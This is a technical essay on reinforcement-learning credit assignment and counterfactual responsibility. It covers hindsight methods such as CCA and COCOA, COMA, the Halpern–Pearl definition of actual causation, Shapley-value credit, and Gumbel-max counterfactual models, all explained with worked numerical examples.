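A more general theorem covers information that does depend on the action. It corrects the resulting bias by multiplying the baseline by π(Aₜ | Xₜ) / P(Aₜ | Xₜ, Φₜ), and both versions of HCA are special cases of it. But the correction can add more variance than the information removes. CCA therefore requires the information to be independent of the action, which makes this ratio 1.

### Teaching a network to forget the action

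Sometimes a designer can choose Φ by hand. In a multiplayer game, for example, the baseline can include what the other players did at the same moment. This requires access to information that the agent may not have, and the designer has to know that the agent's action didn't affect it.

CCA learns Φ instead, using three networks alongside the policy:

- A hindsight network reads the whole episode and produces Φₜ.
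- A value network predicts the return from Xₜ and Φₜ. Its errors also train the hindsight network, which encourages Φₜ to contain whatever helps to predict the return.
- A predictor tries to guess the action from Xₜ and Φₜ.

The most useful thing to put in Φₜ is often the action itself, so a further penalty discourages this:

Σₐ π(a | Xₜ) [ log π(a | Xₜ) − log h(a | Xₜ, Φₜ) ]

where h is the predictor's probability for each action. The penalty is zero when Φₜ tells the predictor nothing beyond the policy's own probabilities, and it grows as the predictor's probabilities move away from those. The penalty trains the hindsight network but not the predictor, which keeps trying to find traces of the action while the hindsight network learns to remove them. Olson and colleagues used a similar contest to remove action information from their compressed Atari screens.

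Φₜ can be computed from the action as long as its value carries no information about the action. In the luck example, the return can identify the action, since a return of 11 is possible only with the better one. Subtracting the action's contribution from the return leaves only the luck, which is what the baseline has to account for.

The unbiasedness theorem assumes perfect independence, but training only approximates it. A weak predictor may miss traces of the action that the value network can still use. Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate predictor results in a poor estimate of luck, which biases learning.

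The paper also describes a version that learns a model of how the outcome depends on the situation, the action and a hidden noise term. After each episode, it infers the noise and gives a sample of it to the baseline. If the model is exact, the samples have the noise's original distribution overall after every action, even though the inference uses the action. Inferring the noise is close to the abduction step in calculating a counterfactual, and it requires an accurate model of the outcome. The paper's experiments used the version without such a model.

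### Keys, apples and doors

The first experiment in Mesnard and colleagues is a guessing task. The agent receives a number C between −10 and 10, chooses a number A in the same range, and earns −(C − A)² plus random noise. Afterwards it also receives feedback that mixes the two numbers with the noise. As the noise increased, the ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while CCA was mostly unaffected.

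However, CCA performed worse when there was very little noise. Φ still contained some information about the action, so the baseline counted part of the agent's own success as luck. Weakening the independence penalty made performance much worse. This is good evidence that the penalty matters, because the experiment changed it directly and kept the task the same.

The second experiment uses a grid world with three rooms. The first contains a key, which earns nothing by itself. The second has ten apples. The third has a door that gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key. In the high-variance version, the apples in each episode are randomly either all worth 1 or all worth 10.

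An agent that collects every apple but ignores the key earns 10 or 100, so its ordinary baseline at the start is 55. If it picks up the key and opens the door, its advantage is 46 when the apples are valuable and −44 when they aren't. If it leaves the key, its advantage is 45 or −45. Using the key changes the return by only 1, while the value of the apples changes it by 90. With a baseline that accounts for the value of the apples, the advantage is 1 with the key and 0 without it, whether or not the apples are valuable.

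An ordinary actor-critic algorithm, which uses a learned value function as its baseline, took about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. CCA learned much faster and also beat both versions of HCA. When every apple was worth 1, the actor-critic and CCA both solved the task perfectly, while both versions of HCA struggled.

One version of the hindsight network uses attention, which weights each step of the episode. This version put most weight on the steps just after the agent picked up an apple, and very little on opening the door. This fits the theory, since the apples show how lucky the agent was, while the door shows what it did with the key. The attention weights are weaker evidence than the penalty experiment, though, for the same reason that a saliency map is.

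The last experiment combines up to six tasks in random order in a 140-step episode. In each task, the agent chooses between two coloured boxes and finds out in a later room whether it chose correctly. Correct choices are worth 80 or 100 in the two easy tasks and between 2 and 10 in the four hard ones. CCA solved all the tasks within 500 million steps. The actor-critic solved only the easy ones, even after 2 billion steps, and HCA learned almost nothing on the hard ones.

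These differences are large, but the researchers designed the environments to make luck the main obstacle. The paper leaves open how well CCA would work in more complex environments, where identifying the luck in an episode may be as hard as solving the task.

### Crediting rewards instead of states

HCA does poorly with keys and apples because the version that works backward from states can credit an action for rewards it did not affect. Meulemans and colleagues show that this happens because a state often contains a record of the agent's past actions.

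Suppose an agent picks up the key half the time and later eats an apple worth 10. If the state at that moment includes the key, the agent must have picked it up, so h is 1 and the ratio h/π is 1/0.5 = 2. After subtracting 1, HCA credits picking up the key with +10 for the apple and leaving it with −10. In an episode without the key, HCA credits leaving it with +10 for the same apple. These credits cancel out over many episodes, but until then they obscure the one reward that does depend on the key.

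If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, each past action can be inferred with certainty from the state reached, and a slightly simplified version of HCA gives exactly the same estimates as REINFORCE. Many realistic environments come close to this. For example, an agent that sees detailed camera images almost never encounters exactly the same state twice.

The method that Meulemans and colleagues propose, COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis), measures whether the action made the *reward* more likely, instead of the exact state in which the reward arrived. Its *contribution coefficient* is

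w(x, a, u) = N(u | x, a) / N(u | x) − 1 = h(a | x, u) / π(a | x) − 1

where u is a rewarding outcome, such as "ate an apple worth 10", and N is the expected number of times it will occur later in the episode. If the agent is equally likely to eat the apple with or without the key, w is 0 and the apple has no effect on the key's credit. If it gets the treasure behind the door only when it has the key, w is +1 for picking up the key and −1 for leaving it.

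COCOA multiplies each later reward by these coefficients and updates all the actions the agent could have taken. The estimate is unbiased if the coefficients are exact and u contains everything needed to predict the reward. Further detail in u tends to add noise. For a simplified case with one action to credit and one reward at the end, the paper proves that using the reward itself as u gives the lowest variance, using states gives more, and REINFORCE never has lower variance than either.

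The main test is a one-dimensional version of the key task, with 100 steps of apples between the key and the door. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved it almost immediately, as quickly as a method that already knew the true value of every action, while HCA did barely better than REINFORCE. When the methods had to learn their coefficients or value functions, COCOA still learned faster than all the others. Its performance also stayed fairly stable as the distance to the door increased, while every other method got worse.

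Identifying a reward by its size can fail when different things earn the same reward. In a test where the treasure was worth the same as one kind of apple, this version of COCOA did noticeably worse. A second version, which identifies rewards by learned features of the objects that produce them, still did well.

COCOA removes luck only when the luck is a separate reward. If the agent in the luck example receives its 0 or 1 separately from its +10 or −10, the coefficients for the lucky and unlucky rewards are 0, and those rewards drop out of the estimate. If it receives the total as one reward, the action can still be identified from a total of 11, so COCOA's estimate is 5.5, the same as REINFORCE's. CCA can in principle handle both cases. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their method can work poorly when each state has its own reward value, and suggest treating rewards as slightly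 random so that several states could have produced the same one.

COCOA also has to learn its coefficients. Its classifier learns only from episodes that follow the current policy, and the version based on reward size learns only from moments when a reward arrives, so it has little data when rewards are rare.

### How counterfactual are these methods?

Mesnard and colleagues point out that an ordinary action value, the expected return from taking an action in a situation, is interventional, not counterfactual, because it averages over new random outcomes instead of keeping the luck of the original episode.

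COCOA is interventional, despite its name. Suppose the lock on the door is jammed in half of all episodes. In one episode, the agent leaves the key behind and the lock works. Picking up the key would certainly have earned the treasure this time, but COCOA's coefficient for the key and the treasure is the same whether or not the lock was jammed. Meulemans and colleagues say that their coefficients correspond to interventions, and leave the full counterfactual to future work. HCA's ratios are also interventional, because they too compare probabilities across many episodes.

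CCA comes closer because it keeps Φ fixed while changing the action. Its last theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, the expected return given the situation, an action and Φ equals the counterfactual return for that action when Φ is all we have observed about the episode. So CCA does abduction using only the part of the record that doesn't depend on the action. It averages over any luck that Φ misses, as an intervention would. Later actions count as luck too, so if an agent picks up the key and then walks past the door, walking past the door is treated as bad luck when evaluating the decision to pick up the key.

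The theorem also assumes that if Φ is independent of the action, the action has no influence on it, rather than two influences that happen to cancel. Guessing the toss of a fair coin breaks this assumption. Whichever side the agent guesses, it wins half the time, so winning is independent of the guess and could serve as Φ. The baseline would then predict each result perfectly, and the advantage would always be zero. A zero advantage is correct on average, since neither guess is better, but it wrongly implies that an agent that guessed heads and won would also have won with tails.

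Mesnard and colleagues argue that mistakes of this kind do no harm in training. Different causal models can fit the same data and disagree about individual episodes, but they agree about the average effect of an action, which is all the agent needs to find the best policy. This seems right for training, but a method that trains agents very well can still be wrong about whether a particular guess lost a particular game.

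In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) make the harsher criticism that HCA, CCA and COCOA are not grounded in structural-causal-model counterfactuals at all.

### Hindsight in later work

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) objects that CCA and COCOA both need a learned model to answer their counterfactual questions. CCA doesn't learn to simulate its environment, but it relies on a learned hindsight network and predictor. The paper's own test counts how often events occur, which makes it exact and easy to check but less general. The paper doesn't compare this test with CCA or COCOA in experiments, so we don't know whether it assigns credit better.

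Hindsight methods have also spread to language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes HCAPO, which looks back over a completed episode to estimate what each step contributed. This avoids running the task again, but the survey warns that knowing the outcome "does not by itself distinguish luck from causal contribution". For example, a language model that reads a match report can't tell whether Alice or Megan deserves the credit for their team's win unless the report describes how each of them played.

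*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains language models that work together, such as a Thinker and a Solver. To credit the Thinker, it subtracts the reward the Solver earns alone from the reward the two earn together. The Solver's solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so it meets the independence condition and is a valid baseline, just as Megan's ability is.

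But a valid baseline may remove little of the luck. The solo attempt can account for the question's difficulty, since both attempts answer the same question, but not for a lucky guess in the joint attempt, because the Solver makes different random choices when it works alone. Removing that luck too would require running both attempts with the same random numbers.

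## How is credit divided when several actions or agents caused an outcome?

Subtracting the Solver's solo reward from the joint reward to find the Thinker's contribution is a version of the legal *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test gives too little credit to causes that can substitute for one another, like the three parties in the parliament, and too much to causes that work only in combination.

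### Suzy, Billy and a vote

Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) gives a modern version in which Suzy is a car's autopilot, Billy is the driver who oversees it, and the broken bottle is an injured pedestrian.

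Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causation* deals with the story by holding some of the facts fixed. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of events caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the events had been different and certain other variables had kept the values they really had. We can choose which variables to hold fixed, or hold none.
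3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit the bottle. If Suzy hadn't thrown and Billy's stone still hadn't hit, the bottle would have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's stone breaks the bottle whether or not he throws. This only works if the model includes a variable for each stone hitting the bottle, because the two throws have the same role in a model that contains only them and the broken bottle.

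Suppose a committee of 11 votes unanimously for a proposal. No single vote made a difference, but any six votes together meet the definition of a cause, because switching all six would defeat the proposal, while switching only five would leave it with a 6–5 majority. Every vote is therefore part of a cause. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes is a cause by itself.

Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced the *degree of responsibility* in 2004 to express this difference as a number. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. After an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before one person's vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, nobody else has to switch, so each winning voter's responsibility is 1. An event that is not part of any cause has a responsibility of 0.

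These numbers measure how close each voter came to deciding the result. They are not shares of it, since they add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and 6 in the close one. Shapley values do divide the result among the voters, and each winning vote gets 1/11 in the unanimous vote and 1/6 in the close one.

### Dividing a joint failure

Suppose a software agent loses a customer's data because it skipped a backup and then deleted the wrong folder. Either mistake alone would have been harmless. If the agent repeated either step, it would make the same mistake there with probability 0.3, regardless of what it did at the other.

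We can test one step at a time by redrawing it (letting the agent choose again) while keeping the other step as it was. The probability of losing the data falls from 1 to 0.3, so each step gets a blame score of 0.7, for a total of 1.4. But redrawing both steps lowers the probability to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a fall of only 0.91. The single-step scores overcount because undoing either mistake is enough to save the data, and we credit each step in full for saving it.

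To calculate Shapley values, let v(C) be the probability of losing the data when the steps in C stay as they were and the agent redraws the others.

| Steps kept as they were | Probability of losing the data |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| The skipped backup | 0.3 |
| The wrong deletion | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

A step adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if we restore it first and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if we restore it second. Each step's share is the average, 0.455, so the two shares add up to 0.91.

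Now suppose either mistake alone would have been enough to lose the data. Redrawing one step changes nothing, because the other mistake is still there, so the single-step tests give both steps zero. Redrawing both reduces the probability of loss from 1 to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The Shapley values divide this fall of 0.49 equally, giving 0.245 to each step.

The shares are unequal when one mistake is more common than the other. If both mistakes are again necessary, but the agent skips the backup 90% of the time and deletes the wrong folder only 10% of the time, the total effect is still 0.91, but the skipped backup gets 0.055 and the wrong deletion gets 0.855. This split makes sense for explaining how the episode differed from the agent's usual behaviour. It would be a poor guide to what to fix, since skipping backups nearly every time is an obvious problem.

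### Credit within a team

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), an algorithm that Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains teams of agents that share a reward. During training, a central critic learns Q(s, a), the expected return when the situation is s and the whole team takes the joint action a. The advantage for agent i is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | oᵢ) Q(s, (b, a₋ᵢ))

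where oᵢ is what agent i has observed, b is an action it could have taken, and a₋ᵢ is what its teammates did. The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*. It keeps the teammates' actions fixed and averages over what agent i might have done instead. Since it doesn't depend on which action agent i took, subtracting it leaves the policy gradient unbiased. The critic can estimate the value of every alternative, so the algorithm doesn't have to run the environment again.

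Suppose two robots earn a reward of 1 if they both lift a table, and each lifts with probability 0.3. If both lift, each robot's baseline is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, and its advantage is 0.7. COMA gives the same answer as the single-step tests for the lost data and overcounts in the same way. If either robot could lift the table alone and both lift, each gets an advantage of zero.

This is fine for training because each robot has to learn only how its own action affects the reward, so the credits don't have to add up. When one robot is strong enough to move the table alone and neither lifts, each gets an advantage of −0.3, so they can still learn to lift from such episodes. But "neither of them" is clearly the wrong explanation of who moved the table. Like COCOA, COMA is interventional despite its name, because Q is an expected return.

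### Agents that respond to one another

The voting and stone-throwing examples are simple because nobody changes their plans in response to anyone else. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies agents that act repeatedly in a shared environment, each with its own limited view. It treats the agents and the environment as one structural causal model and shows that both the but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition can give strange results.

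In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and uses the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Undoing the poisoning alone wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would try again. The but-for test therefore has to change both decisions, and under it the cause of death is the poisoning together with the later decision *not* to poison. The Halpern–Pearl definition does better here because it holds the later decision fixed, so the poisoning alone counts as the cause.

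In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice was a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard couldn't have saved the victim.

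Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that starts with a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent taking it would have had the same *information state*, which is everything it bases its choice on, in the altered episode. Otherwise the action is a *contingency*, something we have to change to reveal the cause. In the first example, the assassin's later decision is a contingency because it depended on seeing that the water was already poisoned. In the second, changing the poisoning of the wine is enough by itself to prevent the outcome, so the minimal set excludes the bodyguard's action.

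However, the new definition does worse on the Suzy and Billy example. It allows only actions as causes and contingencies, so it can't hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit. If neither child sees the other throw, the two throws are a joint cause and each child gets a responsibility of 1/2.

An agent may also be able to reduce its own share of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure can be applied to agents by dividing the number of the agent's actions in a cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency, then taking the highest result over all causes. An assassin who would have tried only once gets a responsibility of 1. An assassin who would have tried again after failing gets only 1/2, despite being more determined to kill the victim, because the second attempt adds an action to the contingency.

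Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency, so both assassins get a responsibility of 1. They also average over all the causes, with adjustable weights, instead of using only the cause that gives the highest result. But the fix covers only the agent's own backup plans. If an accomplice had been ready to poison the water instead, the accomplice's decision would still count as a contingency, and the assassin's responsibility would be 1/2.

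The researchers tested the definitions on a card game for two teams of two. In each round, all four players bid a card for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. The researchers took 250 games that one team had failed to win, with hands of four to eight cards, and searched for changes to up to four of that team's actions that would have made it win. Even in very simple games, the failure to win had many causes. In one five-card game, every player always bid the card that matched the prize's value and the result was a 0–0 draw, yet the search found 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative and a contingency.

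In games where the team played 12 cards in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition typically included at least two actions in causes, whereas the new definition would treat them as contingencies. For the but-for test, it was at least three actions. Correcting for such differences changed the two agents' responsibilities by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. These are the largest changes in any game, so they don't show what happens in a typical one. The researchers also judged the older definitions by the standards of the new one. Their results show that the choice of definition can greatly change the agents' responsibilities, but the case for the new definition still depends on the poisoning examples.

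Trying every combination of actions quickly becomes impractical, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic use a tree search to approximate each agent's responsibility with a fixed amount of computation. They report that it almost always outperformed random and brute-force search in three card games. But when the record of a game left the chance events behind it too uncertain, even unlimited computation could fail to give a good approximation.

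### Through the agents or through the environment

An action can affect an outcome by changing what other agents do or by changing the environment directly. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate these two effects. Its main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, for whom an AI system recommends treatments that a clinician can override. In one episode the treatment fails, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10.

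The method compares three outcomes. Y₀ is what happened. Y₁ is what would have happened after the override. Y_A is a mixture in which the patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but the AI and the clinician then act as they would have done after the override. The total effect is

Y₁ − Y₀ = (Y_A − Y₀) + (Y₁ − Y_A)

The first bracket is the effect that passes through the agents, and the second is the rest, which the paper assigns to the environment. In the sepsis case they are about 0.374 and 0.446, or 45.6% and 54.4% of the total.

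The two parts always add up to the total effect because Y_A cancels out, but the split depends on changing the agents before the environment. The reverse order could give different numbers. In one of the paper's experiments, measuring the effect through the agents and the effect through the environment separately, each against the original episode, gave two numbers that did not add up to the total. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley values do, would avoid having to choose one.

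Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the total effect among the individual agents. In the sepsis case, 26.5% of the total effect passes through the AI's later recommendations, so they suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted how the AI would respond should bear only 73.5% of the blame.

The method divides the environment's part among the patient's states at different steps, based on how much knowing the chance events at each step would reduce uncertainty about that part. Almost all of it goes to step 13. A step's share measures how informative the step is, which differs slightly from how much of the effect passed through it. If nothing in the episode were random, the method couldn't divide the environment's part.

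The researchers also tested a grid world in which a language model acts as a planner, telling two robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. They forced one robot to pick up a green object instead of the pink one the planner had requested, and the planner responded by changing the delivery instructions. The method gave that robot all of the agents' share of the credit and the planner none, because the planner can't affect the grid directly. This seriously limits the method's use for assigning responsibility, since a manager who only gives orders would always get no credit, however much the orders mattered.

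In a larger test, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When they measured the effects through the AI and through the clinician separately, the sum differed from the agents' total effect by as much as 95%. The Shapley values always added up to that total, and they changed in the right direction as the researchers made the clinician more trusting. When the clinician never overrode the AI, and so couldn't pass on any effect, the clinician's share was correctly zero. All these figures depend on an assumption about how the chance events would carry over to the altered episode.

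### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li and colleagues apply Shapley values to the actions of one agent over time. Their method replays a recorded episode in a simulator, with a random selection of the actions redrawn from a reference policy. The drop in return measures how much the redrawn actions contributed together. The Shapley formula then combines the results from many selections into a credit for each action. Each replay contributes to the estimates for every step, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the episode.

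As long as the state and action match the recording, the replay keeps the original episode's random outcomes by reusing the recorded reward and next state. When either the state or the action differs, it samples a new reward and next state.

Li and colleagues want credit to meet four criteria:

- *Causal admissibility*: an action that didn't cause the outcome gets no credit.
- *Causal power*: an action that did cause the outcome gets some credit.
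- *Causal normality*: an action gets more credit if the reference policy would probably have done something else.
- *Causal effect scaling*: an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

The lost-data example illustrates causal normality, since the rare mistake got a credit of 0.855 and the routine one got 0.055. The paper says its credits meet all four criteria, but its proof for causal power is incomplete. The proof shows that at least one term in the Shapley average is not zero, but it doesn't rule out other terms canceling that one out.

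For example, suppose an agent always chooses a British plug and then a British socket, and earns a reward of 1 because they match. The reference policy always chooses American ones. Switching only the plug or only the socket to American would lose the reward, so each choice was a cause. But switching both would keep the reward, so there is no total effect to divide. Each choice gets a credit of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

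The method trains the agent on these credits instead of the environment's rewards, which gives it immediate feedback on actions that affect the return much later. The credits in an episode add up to its return minus the return from a replay in which every action is redrawn from the reference policy. If the reference policy is fixed, the expected total differs from the ordinary expected return only by a constant, so the same policy is best for both. In training, however, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the reference.

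The explanation depends heavily on the choice of reference policy. In a small grid world, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. When the reference is a random policy, nearly every step gets similar credit, because a single mistake could ruin the plan. If the reference is instead a policy that can already walk to the goal but doesn't account for walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit. In both cases, picking up the key earns no immediate reward but gets about as much credit as unlocking the door.

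Li and colleagues built the credits into PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In one of their tests, only the first of 100 steps affects the final reward, and every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Their version learned the task in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE and 5% for ordinary PPO.

In the SkillLuck task, the first of 100 actions chooses between a skill branch, where the final action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0, and a luck branch, where a coin toss does. Without extra noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method did best and all the others got worse. This supports the researchers' explanation that the noise cancels when two versions of an episode share it.

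The Combinatorial Lock tests delayed rewards instead. The agent has to choose correctly at every step to earn 1 at the end, and at each step it can take a shortcut that ends the episode with a little less than half the return. Every method started with one recording of a successful episode. The new method was the only one that still worked with more than 10 steps, and all the others had failed by 15. To do this, it needed both its credits and a second technique that replays the episodes with the largest credits more often. It became less reliable on the longest locks, because redrawing random actions almost always breaks a long correct sequence.

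The new method has an advantage in these comparisons because it can replay an episode from the same starting point, which many real environments don't allow. On the lock, it needed fewer episodes than the other methods but ran 16 replays for every recorded episode, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't need less simulation overall.

### Does luck get zero credit?

Li and colleagues claim that none of the prominent earlier methods can distinguish skill from luck. They use a simpler version of SkillLuck in which the agent acts at random. In their view, a good method should give the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch, and give the last action on the luck branch no credit. They report that only their method does both, and that among the other methods, only the ordinary advantage gives the last action on the luck branch no credit.

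The claim about the last action seems too strong. On the luck branch, the reward is equally likely after either action, so COCOA assigns zero credit if its coefficients are exact. The paper's comparison table also lists COCOA as giving no credit to actions that aren't causes, although the table is based on a different task.

Earlier methods can also have a good reason to treat the two branches alike. A random agent wins half the time on either branch, so its first action makes no difference on average. The first action deserves more credit on the skill branch only if we are asking about particular episodes.

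Whether the new method gives luck zero credit in a particular episode depends on how the replay treats the coin. Suppose the reward arrives right after the last action. If the replay changes that action, it no longer matches the recording, so the replay draws a new reward, in effect tossing the coin again. The table shows the exact credits under the paper's replay rules, with the agent's own random policy as the reference. The last two columns show what the credits would be if the coin landed the same way whatever the agent did.

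| Episode | First action | Last action | First action, same coin | Last action, same coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, win | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, win | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, loss | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the paper's rules, the last action on the luck branch gets credit for every win and blame for every loss, although it affected neither, and its credit is zero only on average. The first action gets more credit for a lucky win than for a skilful one. The new method therefore passes its own test only if we average over the wins and losses on the luck branch.

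This doesn't contradict the causal admissibility criterion. In the model behind the replay, each action has its own coin, so changing the action can change the result. The longer SkillLuck task mostly avoids the problem because the lucky reward arrives at step 2, long before the last action. However, a coin-flip example in the paper's appendix uses the same coin for both actions, which the paper's replay rules don't allow.

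As with CCA and the guessed coin toss, the errors average out in training, but they would mislead someone asking why the agent lost a particular game.

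## Can data settle what would have happened in a single episode?

In the SkillLuck task, the credit for the last action on the luck branch depends on whether a different action would have meant a new coin toss. No experiment on the task could show whether it would have.

### Three models of one penalty

Suppose a robot footballer scores half of the penalties it aims left and half of those it aims right. On one penalty it aims left and misses. Would it have scored if it had aimed right? At least three causal models fit the robot's record.

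- The aim never matters. On half of all penalties the goalkeeper saves everything, and on the other half a shot to either side goes in.
- The aim always decides. The goalkeeper picks a side before the kick, always saves a shot to that side and never saves one to the other.
- The outcome is redrawn. Each side has its own chance event, so a miss on the left carries no information about the right.

The table shows how often each kind of penalty occurs under each model. The last column gives the probability that aiming right would have scored, given that aiming left missed.

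| Model | Either side scores | Only left scores | Only right scores | Neither scores | Right would have scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never matters | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always decides | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Redrawn | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In every row, shooting left and shooting right each score half the time. Even if we chose the robot's aim at random for a million penalties, all three models would still fit the results. To tell them apart, we would need to see both shots on the same penalty, but as *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) points out, we observe only one potential outcome per case. A video of the goalkeeper's dive would help, because it records something we have to treat as chance when we only have the scores. But the same problem arises for anything we still have to treat as chance after watching the video.

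The data sometimes come close to an answer. Let p be the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken, and q the probability of the outcome we are asking about under the alternative. The counterfactual probability then lies between

max(0, (p + q − 1) / p) and min(1, q / p)

because the two events must overlap by at least p + q − 1 and can't overlap by more than the smaller of p and q. For the penalty, p and q are both 0.5, and the range is 0 to 1. If the robot scored only 20% of the time on the left and 90% on the right, a miss on the left would have p = 0.8 and q = 0.9. Aiming right would then have scored with a probability of at least 0.875, whichever model is true.

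### Choosing a model by assumption

The traditional way to get a single answer is to assume *monotonicity*. If aiming right scores at least as often as aiming left, we assume that it never misses a penalty that aiming left would have scored. Suppose right scores 70% of the time and left 50%. Right must then score on every penalty where left does, plus another 20% of all penalties. After a miss on the left, the probability that right would have scored is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. If both sides score equally often, the assumption applies in both directions, so aim never changes the outcome. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes monotonicity as plausible but untestable. It is false for a goalkeeper who picks a side, because aiming left can then score on a penalty that aiming right would have missed.

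Monotonicity covers only two outcomes, and Oberst and Sontag wanted to extend it to more. In one of their examples, an action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative has probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A program can choose an outcome for either action by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and picking a random point. A point between 0.25 and 0.5 gives outcome 2 under the first action. Under the alternative, the same point gives outcome 3 if the segments are in numerical order, but outcome 4 if segment 4 comes before segment 3. The order doesn't change how often each outcome occurs under either action, so we can't learn it from data.

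Outcome 3 is a strange answer here, because the alternative action makes it less likely while leaving outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. Let pⱼ be the probability of outcome j under the action taken and p′ⱼ its probability under the alternative. If outcome i happened, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

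p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the outcome could have changed to 4 but not to 3. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

The *Gumbel-max model* satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome j a score of log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is the outcome's probability and gⱼ is noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs. We can sample the noise by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). With Gumbel noise, outcome j occurs with probability exactly pⱼ. To compute a counterfactual, we keep the noise and change the probabilities.

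Suppose a self-driving car takes the motorway and arrives late, and the passengers wonder whether the back road would have been better.

| Route | Early | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Back road | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the noise for the three outcomes was 1.5, 0.2 and 1.4, the motorway scores are −0.11, −0.49 and 0.20, so the car is late. The back road's scores are 0.58, −0.72 and −0.21, so it would have been early. But if the noise for "early" was only 0.1, the car would have been late on both routes. We don't know the real noise, so Oberst and Sontag sample many sets of noise values that would have produced the observed outcome and count how often each result occurs.

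We can also calculate the answer exactly. If rⱼ is the ratio p′ⱼ / pⱼ, the probability that outcome i would have stayed the same is

1 / Σⱼ pⱼ max(1, rⱼ / rᵢ)

For the late car, this is 1 / (0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1), or 0.67. The next table shows what would have happened on the back road for each result on the motorway.

| Result on the motorway | Early on the back road | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
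| Early | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On time | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Late | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Average, weighted by how often each result occurs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The bottom row matches the back road's true probabilities, so the Gumbel-max model fits every possible experiment. A model that redraws the result from scratch fits them too, but the probability that the back road would have prevented the late car's delay is 0.33 under the Gumbel-max model and 0.8 under the redrawing one. The probabilities of the two routes are consistent with any value from 0.33 to 1.

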